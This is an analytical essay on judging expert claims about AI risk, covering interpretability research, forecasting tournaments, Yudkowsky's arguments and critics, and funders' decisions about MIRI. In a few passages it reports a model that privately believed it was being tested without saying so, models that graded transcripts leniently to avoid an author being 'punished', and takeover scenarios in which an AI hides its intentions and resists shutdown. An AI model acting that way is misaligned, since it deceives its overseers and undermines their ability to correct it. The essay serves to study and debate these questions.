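Interpretability research tries to work out what is going on inside an AI model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalled that its founders made interpretability central to the company from the start. He wrote that he would "bet strongly" on having a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in its models by 2027. He had reason for optimism, because a technique called the sparse autoencoder had picked out more than 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized model, though he thought that even a small model might contain a billion.

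On December 3, 2026, the company's interpretability team announced different priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

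One of the newer methods translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Anthropic now uses tools of this type as the basis for some monitors it runs on its models, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

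The bet that interpretability will become useful for safety is doing well, but the bet that we will come to understand the whole model is doing badly. Amodei's period of five to ten years has at least three years left. The team had other reasons to switch. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who monitor them by reading their written reasoning may miss more. AI systems have also misbehaved in ways that somebody has to investigate now. The team could sensibly have changed course even if full understanding were still within reach, so the change is weaker evidence against the old goal than it first appears.

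Some researchers think the old goal is closer than ever. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the company Goodfire in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. Researchers had concluded that networks save space by packing unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that nobody could read a network without first untangling them. The standard example was a car detector that Cammarata and his colleague Chris Olah found in an image model in 2019, which seemed to store "car" in neurons for dogs. Cammarata now says that no part of the network extracts "car" from those neurons, and that this was the only such circuit he ever saw. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in a recent language model have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

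He calls this a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what he counts as one job or two. But if he is right, many researchers spent about seven years building their intuitions on a mistake that their daily work didn't correct. If he is wrong, a founder of the subfield misjudged it after many months of study. A grant-maker can't tell from outside which is true. Either way, years of full-time work on a research direction didn't give experts the clear feedback that a chess player gets from losing a game.

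Researchers can speed up the feedback, though. Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes how the team spent the first half of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activity more faithfully. The numbers improved, but he says, "I honestly don't think I learned that much." Then the team tested the technique on tasks with right answers. It was good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but worse than much simpler methods at detecting a concept the team had chosen in advance. Now the team aims to explore an idea for about two weeks before looking for an objective task that would show whether it has found anything useful.

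This gives a researcher perhaps 25 small results a year before one large one, though someone still has to judge whether the small results predict the large one. A grant-maker should give the researcher's pessimism about a direction more weight if it comes from watching the direction fail a series of such tests than if it comes from having been in the field while the direction was fashionable.

### When no experiment can settle it

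Nanda's remedy requires something to measure, which some alignment research doesn't have yet. In a 2025 essay on whether AI could take over alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it.

- In some work there is a number to improve, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word. Anyone can see whether it went up.
- In ordinary science people have to interpret results and decide what to try next, but they can test an interpretation with another experiment. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research here and calls it empirical. Interpretability is an example.
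- In conceptual research people think about a question, argue about it and come to a view, but they never get to see the answer. His examples outside AI are philosophy, futurism and certain political debates. In alignment, it includes describing how an AI might come to deceive its developers, and judging whether an overall safety plan is sound.

Carlsmith argues mainly from history that conceptual work is harder to evaluate. Physicists and biologists have made a lot of progress that nearly all of them recognize, while philosophers still have many of their old disagreements. He thinks careful thinking gives some signal, but a weak one. Some alignment researchers think conceptual work is almost the only kind that matters, and others think it's basically irrelevant.

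If that's right, a researcher could do conceptual work for 20 years and learn very few lessons from it. His intuitions about which plans are sound would then resemble the stock picker's theories about the market, but with even less feedback behind them, since the stock picker finds out how his shares performed.

People who do this work can fairly reply that they get constant feedback. If a theorist claims to have proved something, a colleague can find the gap within days. If he proposes a safety scheme, someone will try to invent a case in which it fails. Suppose he suggests having two AIs debate a question in front of a human judge, expecting the honest one to expose the other's mistakes. A critic might describe an argument so long that no one could find the mistake in it. The theorist would then learn in an afternoon what an experimenter might have needed a year to discover. Carlsmith himself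 notes that feedback on conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments, and that this might make such work easier to automate than empirical research.

The reply is strongest for proofs. Shanteau listed mathematicians among the professions that perform well, and Carlsmith names formal methods and experiments as the two things that make research easy to evaluate. But a proof only shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Whether a real AI will satisfy those assumptions is usually still a conceptual question, or one that requires an experiment nobody can run yet.

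A theorist who has seen counterexamples defeat 200 alignment schemes has learned to recognize broken ones. He has had no working scheme to learn from, because none has yet kept a superhuman AI safe. So if he says a plan has a hole in it somewhere, the grant-maker should take him seriously and give him a few days to find it. If he says a plan would work, his experience gives her much less reason to believe him.

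Criticism is the weakest of the three kinds of feedback, since the critic may share the author's mistake. A theorist whose friends all accept the same starting point can get their approval for decades, even if it is wrong. Philosophers have always had critics, but criticism hasn't settled their disagreements.

Judgments that had no feedback when they were made can also become testable later. Proposals for AI debate and worries about deceptive AI began as arguments on paper, and researchers found ways to test some of them as models became more capable. People who wrote down conceptual predictions years ago now have something like a track record, though a partial one, and it is worth checking before relying on their newer predictions.

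### How likely a catastrophe is

Humanity has never built an AI much more capable than itself, so we have no record to check experts' judgments against. By the time we have one, it may be too late to help anyone. We can still compare what different kinds of experts believe and see whether those who do better on smaller questions tend to take one side.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 experts on threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters. They answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some questions would resolve within a few years and others not until 2100. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Months of argument did little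 to close the gap.

The institute followed this with *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics at 0.12%. They spent eight weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

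The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were closer. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about how fast the world can change, and each side based its view of that on a lifetime of other evidence. It's hard to see how an outsider could check which side's general sense of history is better.

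The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for 38 of the original tournament's short-term questions that have since resolved. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall. As individuals, neither experts nor superforecasters beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so.

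| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

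All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one outcome than to four. Multiplying their likelihood ratios, which would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence. The averages (24.6% against 9.7%) give a ratio of only about 2.5. The experts may also just expect more progress in whatever field they study. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

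Being right about benchmarks perhaps makes someone a little more believable about catastrophe, but not much more. Suppose both sides in the follow-up think there is a 90% chance of very powerful AI by 2100. If rapid progress convinced everyone that such AI was certain to arrive, and changed nothing else, the skeptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.12% to 0.13% and the worried group's from 20% to 22%, so the gap would not narrow. Faster progress would also leave less time to prepare, which might push both estimates up further, but we couldn't tell by how much from a score on a mathematics test.

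The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate short-term forecasters held different views about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters gave much the same range of long-term estimates, so we can't use short-term skill to pick a side, even if it does carry over to long-term questions. The result doesn't prove that the skill fails to carry over, since nobody knows the long-term answers yet. We may learn more from the comparison when more questions resolve in 2030.

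Some researchers have changed their estimates a great deal. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Others in the field still give far higher estimates, with Eliezer Yudkowsky's near certainty. The figures aren't all directly comparable, because Dalrymple assumed no further progress on alignment, while Amodei's 25% was the chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction.

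The more hopeful researchers are responding to real observations. Language models picked up a fair understanding of human values from their training text, which few people expected in 2019, and AI has improved gradually enough for developers to correct some mistakes and try again. The grant-maker can judge that evidence for herself.

But all of these observations come from models that people can still more or less supervise. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models "aren't really superhuman yet". Researchers are a bit like fire commanders facing their first skyscraper fire. Their experience should count for a lot when they predict how next year's model will behave. If the senior researcher is pessimistic about the project because he thinks catastrophe is nearly certain, the grant-maker should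 listen to his arguments, but his years in the field give her little reason to adopt his estimate.

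## A worked case: Eliezer Yudkowsky's confidence and his critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known person who thinks AI catastrophe is nearly certain, and he has said that he can't fully convey why. Other researchers have explained in detail where they think his arguments don't justify his confidence. Most of that exchange took place in 2021 and 2022, so we can compare parts of it with how AI has developed since.

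### What he claims

According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky set out to build an AI with general human abilities, realized it could be very hard to control, and turned to making AI safe. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He also helped introduce the founders of Google DeepMind to their first funder, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025).

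In late 2021 MIRI released long written conversations between Yudkowsky and other researchers. In June 2022 he published his case as a list of 43 points, *AGI Ruin*. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, wrote a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an immediate halt to building AI much smarter than people.

The core of the argument has four steps.

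1. An AI can be very intelligent and have almost any goal, so greater intelligence won't automatically make it kind.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch you off.
3. Training rewards an AI for how it behaves, which doesn't settle what it will aim for in new circumstances. Yudkowsky's main example is evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people who use contraception.
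4. Researchers can experiment on weak systems, but their methods have to work the first time on a system that could kill everyone, because nobody would survive to correct a mistake.

Yudkowsky doesn't think AI alignment is impossible. In MIRI's version of *AGI Ruin*, which he revised in 2025, he writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future we could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He would also settle for much less than perfect safety, such as a powerful AI with under a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But he thinks we aren't on course to get even that.

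The four steps make a serious case that advanced AI is dangerous, but they don't seem to make disaster nearly certain. Someone could accept each step as probable and still put the chance of disaster at 30%. The rest of Yudkowsky's confidence must come from something other than these steps.

### The part he can't convey

In one of the 2021 conversations, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky what the idea of "utility" covered. The idea is that a mind choosing between plans weighs how much it wants each outcome against how likely the outcome is. Yudkowsky answered that to have the concept as he has it, Ngo would need to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". One exercise might be to take a few dozen people or machines whose choices seem to break the rules of utility and work out how to drain money from each. He added that most of the people he argues with have never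 successfully used a generalization this deep, so trying to convey the real source of his knowledge "feels doomed".

*AGI Ruin* has a similar passage about the ability to notice lethal problems without someone else pointing them out. Yudkowsky calls this ability "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery" and says he doesn't know how to train it into others. He also says some of his analysis is certainly wrong, though not necessarily in a hopeful direction.

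Ngo asked Yudkowsky for successful predictions that people had made using the theory of utility. Yudkowsky said there weren't many, because people usually already know from common sense what the theory would predict. Evolutionary theory predicts that people will enjoy sex, for example, but nobody is impressed because everyone knew it already. He would have liked a theory that had already made a series of detailed predictions. But we have only two major examples of a general problem-solving process, natural selection and human beings, and he thought it better to reason carefully from those than to claim ignorance. Ngo replied that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and that making predictions in advance is almost the only reliable way to guard against this.

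Yudkowsky has a point that facts we already know can support a theory. The facts he mentions, that people want some things more than others and look for ways around obstacles, support the claim that a capable AI will pursue goals. But that claim is only one part of his case, and these facts don't show whether people can shape those goals in time.

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed an old mistake of Yudkowsky's. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson about how AI would develop, and concentrated on AI that improves itself by rewriting its own code. He told Ngo that he had overlooked a more boring possibility, that people would make rapid progress just by using far more computing power. He thought the argument about self-improvement was still correct, but that something else had happened first. Ngo answered that the old argument had depended on an unstated assumption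 that nothing else would make it less relevant, and that the current argument for extinction depends on the same assumption. Yudkowsky said he already allowed for surprises, but he put the chance that one would save us below 10%.

Ngo's reply seems right to me. Someone who has seen a surprise undermine a confident argument should expect another, even without knowing what it will be. But a surprise can also make things worse, and the one Yudkowsky missed in 2008 brought powerful AI sooner.

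### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano answered the list two weeks after it appeared, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He is a good critic because he shares much of the worry. He begins with 19 points of agreement, including that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking control from humanity, and that no current plan for preventing this is likely to work without a lot of revision.

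He then lists 27 disagreements, of which these three give the flavor.

- Yudkowsky is right that the first really dangerous AI allows no second try. But he often writes as if researchers also couldn't learn from failures before then, and they can.
- Training an AI is less like natural selection than like breeding animals, because the breeder chooses which traits to keep. If people had carefully bred humans for friendliness, humans would quite likely be friendly, at least up to the highest abilities people have now.
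- MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an AI that would let people shut it down. Yudkowsky treats this as a sign that the approach is unworkable. Christiano replies that MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve.

The last of these concerns feedback. If a small group fails at a problem, it has learned that the problem is hard for that group. Twenty years of such failures could make anyone pessimistic, whether or not a larger field would have succeeded.

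Christiano concludes that Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but makes confident assertions "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". Much of the case, he says, seems to rest on intuitions that Yudkowsky feels the evidence has confirmed. He argues that if the past 20 years did confirm these intuitions, people who have them should predict the future better than people who don't. To test this, he offered to make predictions on any questions Yudkowsky chose, or to choose some himself.

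Yudkowsky's intuitions might instead have come from working through many arguments, as a mathematician's feeling about a conjecture comes from having proved similar theorems. But if two mathematicians have opposite feelings about a conjecture, they should settle it with a proof. So Yudkowsky should write out his arguments and answer objections to them.

The prediction test is fair. If a way of thinking gives the same forecasts as its rivals for 20 years, everything that happens in that time is equally likely on each view, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence favors none of them. Yudkowsky can't have learned from those years that his way of thinking is better unless it led him to expect something that others didn't.

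The comparison with mathematicians works less well, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof and alignment researchers have no similar standard. Two alignment researchers could argue honestly for years without resolving their disagreement. But even in mathematics, an outsider has no reason to side with the more confident mathematician until someone produces a proof.

In a comment on Christiano's essay, Ngo argued that if Yudkowsky understood his central ideas well enough to justify such confidence, he wouldn't have found them so hard to explain in the 2021 conversations. This would be a bad argument against a chick sexer or a nurse, who can be right thousands of times without being able to say how. It is a better argument against Yudkowsky because he says the idea he can't get across is simple and general, and people usually manage to explain such ideas to a capable listener.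 Teaching is a separate skill from understanding, though, and Ngo accepts that some earlier listeners were bad at following Yudkowsky.

Another commenter had privately written a list of disagreements when *AGI Ruin* came out, and found 11 of them in Christiano's essay too. That suggests Christiano's objections weren't just his own. Yudkowsky asked why the list had been private, and whether people were afraid to disagree until Christiano did. If they were, public agreement with Yudkowsky before June 2022 was weaker evidence for his views than it seemed.

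### The one bet they could find

Yudkowsky and Christiano did put numbers on one question, whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. They also looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

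AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, and Christiano conceded. Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favor. If no AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favor. Yudkowsky also did better than the AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, who put the chance of a gold medal at 8.6%.

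Christiano had said beforehand that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and had little to do with deep facts about intelligence. The medal also depended partly on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the systems solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. They failed on the hardest problem. Christiano had separately given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years.

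The result is a reason to take Yudkowsky a bit more seriously when he says that AI will be able to do something soon, but it is almost no evidence about whether AI will kill us.

### Garfinkel's list of old predictions

Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, looked further back, at Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. He thought many people, especially newcomers, were frightened because Yudkowsky was, and that they should know about these predictions. The clearest examples follow.

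| Date | What Yudkowsky expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999, aged about 20 | Nanotechnology by 2010, powerful enough to destroy the planet and virtually certain to be misused | Nobody has built it |
| 2001 | His own small team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | The team never built one |
| 2008 | A small team with a few deep insights and little computing power would build an AI that rewrote itself and soon transformed the world | The leading AI systems have needed enormous amounts of computing power and data |

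Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when the published arguments still had large gaps. But Garfinkel concedes that his examples are cherry-picked, that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better, and that Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Yudkowsky hasn't asked anyone to defer to him, and has often warned against deferring too much.

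After a long discussion, Garfinkel published some second thoughts. He said he should have disclosed that he had picked the examples that immediately came to mind, from old papers and mailing lists he had read a few years before. He also conceded that he had not adequately supported his claim that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other people who have thought hard about the subject. He had done little to weigh the misses against Yudkowsky's early insight and long experience. But he still thought Yudkowsky was biased toward dramatic, overconfident predictions. He rejected the excuse that everyone writes foolish things when young, because few 20-year-olds decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone and devote their working lives to preventing it.

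A critic's list of Yudkowsky's errors shows that he can be very sure of a dramatic claim about technology that turns out to be false, and that one such claim was a lot like his present one. We can't use it to estimate how often he is wrong.

### What his defenders say

Ngo disliked Garfinkel's method and replied in the comments on the essay. He wrote that Yudkowsky had been among the first to think seriously about a very hard subject, that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for such work, and that people with clean records mostly haven't made big claims.

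He is right that we shouldn't compare Yudkowsky's misses with those of someone who never predicted anything. But if original thinkers are often wrong, we have reason to doubt them when they claim 99% confidence, even though they are worth reading. Garfinkel gave the example of the theory that covid escaped from a laboratory. The first person to take it seriously, when others dismissed it, isn't necessarily the best judge today of whether it is true.

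Ngo also argued that the direction of Yudkowsky's views deserves more deference than almost anyone else's, even if his confidence doesn't. He thinks we defer mainly to find out which ideas to take seriously, and the exact probability matters less. This position has good support. Christiano, who disagrees with Yudkowsky on 27 points, agrees on 19 others that most people would find alarming. Hundreds of scientists have since signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as MIRI notes. But some of that agreement may itself come from deference. Garfinkel observed that an essay Yudkowsky published in April 2022 caused a great stir despite containing no substantial new arguments.

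The probability can greatly affect decisions. Rohin Shah, a researcher in the discussion, considered spending money to prevent a pandemic that would wipe out humanity. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone anyway, that money helps in only one case in 10,000. If the figure is 50%, it helps in one case in two, so it is worth 5,000 times as much. In response, Ngo proposed correcting Yudkowsky's numbers for overconfidence and then giving his whole outlook some weight in the decision, instead of taking one figure from it.

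### Can the ending be clear when the path isn't?

In another of the 2021 exchanges, Yudkowsky described how an AI might plot against its makers and then warned that the details could easily be wrong. He thought the outcome was much more predictable than the steps leading to it. This can happen, as when we know that a grandmaster will beat a beginner at chess but can't predict the moves.

We know that because people have played such games countless times, whereas nobody has seen a contest between humanity and a superintelligence. The bigger problem is that the ending is easy to predict only for someone who has already decided that extremely powerful AI will have the wrong goals. Christiano agrees that humanity would have very little chance against such an AI if it did, but he and Yudkowsky disagree about whether it will. The answer depends on how much researchers learn from weaker systems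 and how much those systems help with the research, both of which are part of the path to that ending.

Yudkowsky's view is also hard to test, because he expects that a sufficiently clever AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. Several quiet years would therefore fit his view about as well as a more hopeful one. He would still lose some credibility if certain events happened. In the discussion of the bet, he named some that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends.

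Some of the view's peripheral claims can be tested, but no one would be alive to confirm the central one. That claim could still be true, but Yudkowsky can't have learned to judge such claims by seeing how they turned out, so we have to judge it by the arguments.

### The book and its reviewers

The 2025 book was a chance to supply more of those arguments. The philosopher Will MacAskill reviewed it and was disappointed because he had expected the strongest version of the case, as he explained in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than Yudkowsky's earlier writing but less coherent, with "premises that aren't fully explained". *Contra Collier on IABIED* replied that Collier had lost sight of the big picture, while other critics had argued over the details without doing so. In *The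 Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Kraus reached the conclusion stated in the title.

The most useful exchange was about what the book is meant to prove. The reply to MacAskill argued that it's hard to be more than 90% sure of everything that would have to go right in a race to superintelligence, so the race has at least a 10% chance of ending in ruin. MacAskill answered that he had never disputed a 10% chance, and that the book argues for something far stronger. Other defenders have said that the book isn't meant to show that readers should be more than 90% confident that its title is true.

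If the critics are right, Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty is still an unarticulated judgment, even after a whole book. A reader might well decide that a 10% chance of everyone dying is reason enough to stop, and so agree with them about what to do without deferring to them about the probability.

One reviewer later reported evidence against his own objection. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* had complained that the book never shows why a capable AI must come to want things. When he reposted the review, he added a note about an Anthropic experiment in which AI models graded transcripts. When the models were told that a bad grade would get a transcript's author "punished", they gave good grades about 74% of the time. When they were told that a good grade would lead to punishment, and had no memory of the earlier task, they gave good grades 3% of the time.

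The models seem to have been pursuing an aim outside the grading task, which supports Yudkowsky. But the aim looks like mercy, which is hardly alien to humans.

### What AI has shown since

Yudkowsky told Ngo in September 2021, "I expect AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialized." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human abilities.) Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. One company was already selling such rides around Phoenix when he wrote this, so he presumably meant wider commercial use. He also gave no probability. Even so, the prediction looks wrong, and it is more recent than anything on Garfinkel's list.

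A larger disagreement was about the order of events. Christiano expected AI to become useful for research, including alignment research, well before it could overpower us. He understood Yudkowsky to expect AI to improve itself extremely fast before making superhuman contributions to other fields. In November 2026 Anthropic's AI, guided by one of the company's mathematicians, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and people are still in charge. That is evidence for Christiano's view, if he described Yudkowsky's correctly, but it doesn't show that AI will speed up alignment research enough to matter.

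They also disagreed about whether we can understand what goes on inside an AI. *AGI Ruin* said of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, that its thoughts very likely contained "nothing that would translate well into comprehensible human thinking". Christiano thought such pessimism unreasonable in someone who hadn't followed the field. Anthropic's newer tools translate some of a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. But as Lindsey wrote in December 2026, fully understanding its models is no longer the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. I think the evidence favors Christiano, though less strongly than he might have hoped.

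The same tools showed that a model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Christiano thought researchers could study deceptive AI before it became dangerous, and they have begun to. Yudkowsky also deserves some credit, since he had warned that AI would learn to look better behaved than it is. In *AGI Ruin* he supposed that about half of the problems a superintelligence will cause might first appear after deception does. If so, learning to handle the deception we can see now won't prepare us for those later problems.

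### What each check yields

Yudkowsky has had no feedback on his most famous claim, but he has more than 20 years of practice at finding flaws in proposals for making AI safe.

How much weight Yudkowsky's judgment deserves depends on the claim. Researchers should look for a flaw when he says a particular plan has one, and his early start is a good reason to listen when he says a neglected danger deserves attention. But skill at finding flaws or noticing neglected dangers doesn't show that he can tell a 30% chance of extinction from a 99% chance.

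Yudkowsky's record contains one properly scored bet, which he won at a ratio of 2, and several bold failed predictions selected by a critic. Nobody seems to have scored every resolved claim in the 2008 debate, the 2021 conversations and *AGI Ruin*. There is plenty of material, and scoring it would take a careful person a few weeks. We would learn more from that than from further argument about whether his record is good.

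The 2021 conversations came close to testing whether Yudkowsky could explain his reasons to a near-peer. Ngo and Christiano knew the subject, argued with him at length and took him seriously, but in 2022 both still thought his confidence was unjustified. Soares shares that confidence, but he is a colleague at the same institute, so he isn't an independent listener. Perhaps Ngo and Christiano lack the ability that Yudkowsky can't teach, but an outsider can't distinguish that from his argument being too weak.

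Suppose someone has read the arguments on both sides, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and wants to know how far to move toward Yudkowsky's view. To reach 99% on his word alone, she would need a likelihood ratio of about 900. The nurses' highest worry score had a ratio of about 40, and the nurses were judging patients in front of them and learned the outcome within a day or so. Yudkowsky has been extremely confident about technological doom before, so he might well be confident now even if he were wrong. If she thinks he would be this sure 60% of the time when such a claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 1.5 and her estimate rises from 10% to 14%. A generous ratio of 3 would take her to 25%.

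Both ratios are guesses. If the grant-maker's senior researcher got his near certainty from reading Yudkowsky, she shouldn't adjust her estimate again for the researcher's view.

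## Decide what to fund or do when the claim cannot be checked

Funders have to decide where to give money before anyone knows which experts are right. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) spent years deciding how much to give MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, and published its reasons along the way, so we can judge each decision by what the funder knew at the time.

### The refusal of 2012

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, and donors kept asking him about MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. He answered in a long essay that he didn't recommend it, and that withholding money would probably do more for its mission than giving.

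For a long time he had attributed his doubts to his own poor understanding. He began to trust those doubts after the institute's supporters failed to answer three objections over many conversations.

- The institute hoped to give a superhuman AI goals so well designed that it would be safe to switch on. Karnofsky thought this would end in disaster more than 90% of the time, even if 100 brilliant people had checked the design, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.
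- The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an "agent" that acts on the world. He thought it could be a "tool", like a map program that suggests a route and leaves the driving to you.
- He thought AI would probably change so much along the way that any theory of safe goals written in 2012 would turn out to be irrelevant.

He also had complaints about the institute. It had few impressive endorsements, and it had passed up chances to test itself on projects whose success outsiders could recognize. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, out of a budget of $541,080. The institute's executive director said after reading a draft that the complaints were either correct or had never been clearly answered in writing.

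Some supporters argued that because humanity's survival was at stake, even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. Karnofsky and the institute's most prominent people rejected this argument. A funder who accepted it would have no reason to ask whether a grantee was any good, and would give to whoever described the biggest disaster.

Karnofsky thought preventing human extinction was a promising cause, and he suggested that donors who cared about it put their money in a fund for later grants. Donors who doubt the only organization in a field can therefore save their money for later, unless a few years' delay would ruin the chance to solve the problem.

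### Why the experts were silent

Karnofsky had given most weight to how few people with relevant expertise endorsed the institute. He explained why this was a mistake in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). He had assumed that any important topic has experts, and that if they ignored the institute, they must have strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish.

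In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and got to know people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly weren't interested in MIRI's questions, or were afraid of looking unserious, and didn't seem to have definite reasons for dismissing the risk. The next year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case more carefully. Karnofsky would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore the book or pan it. Instead Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher, agreed that the problem was real, and many of the book's points seemed to be new to people in the field. None of the researchers Karnofsky heard from used his distinction between tools and agents. He concluded that the subject had no established field of experts, and that nobody had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

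An expert's silence counts against a claim only if the expert has examined it, and many of these experts apparently hadn't. Karnofsky could have discovered that in 2012 by asking ten AI researchers for their best objection to the claim and seeing whether they had one ready. He tried his tool idea on friends in technical fields, who often found it intuitive, but he learned only that they liked his objection. He still needed to know whether the experts already had one.

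He was right to change his mind about the danger. That didn't settle whether MIRI's research would help, because noticing a neglected problem takes different skills from solving it.

### Five results and twelve reviewers

In 2016, Open Philanthropy tried to answer the second question. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results and chose reviewers for five of them. The reviewers were four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's plans.

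Most of the reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if powerful AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years but gave $500,000.

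MIRI told Open Philanthropy beforehand that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If that was true, the disappointing reviews were only weak evidence that it hadn't. Suppose a funder starts out 30% sure that MIRI has made substantial progress.

| | Reviewers unimpressed if there was progress | Reviewers unimpressed if there wasn't | Funder's estimate after poor reviews |
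|---|---|---|---|
| Good work usually impresses reviewers | 30% | 95% | 12% |
| MIRI is right about reviewers | 80% | 95% | 27% |

The review could still have been worth doing. In the second row, good reviews would have been four times as likely if MIRI had made progress as if it had not, and would have raised the funder's estimate to 63%. But the funder should have known that the most likely result would barely change its estimate.

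MIRI deserves some credit for predicting the poor reviews in advance, since the same remark made afterward would have sounded like an excuse. But the prediction's success is no evidence that the research was good, because a group that had made no progress could have predicted poor reviews just as accurately.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, published the probabilities he had given for the outside reviews.

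| Paper's subject | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proof-checking program that reasons about itself | 25% | 65% | 10% | The reviewer found it technically impressive |
| Probabilities for logical statements | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither reviewer was excited by the result |
| Forecasting when answers arrive very late | 35% | 57% | 8% | One reviewer found gaps in the proof, and the other thought it added very little |
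| Approximate answers to hard computations | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |

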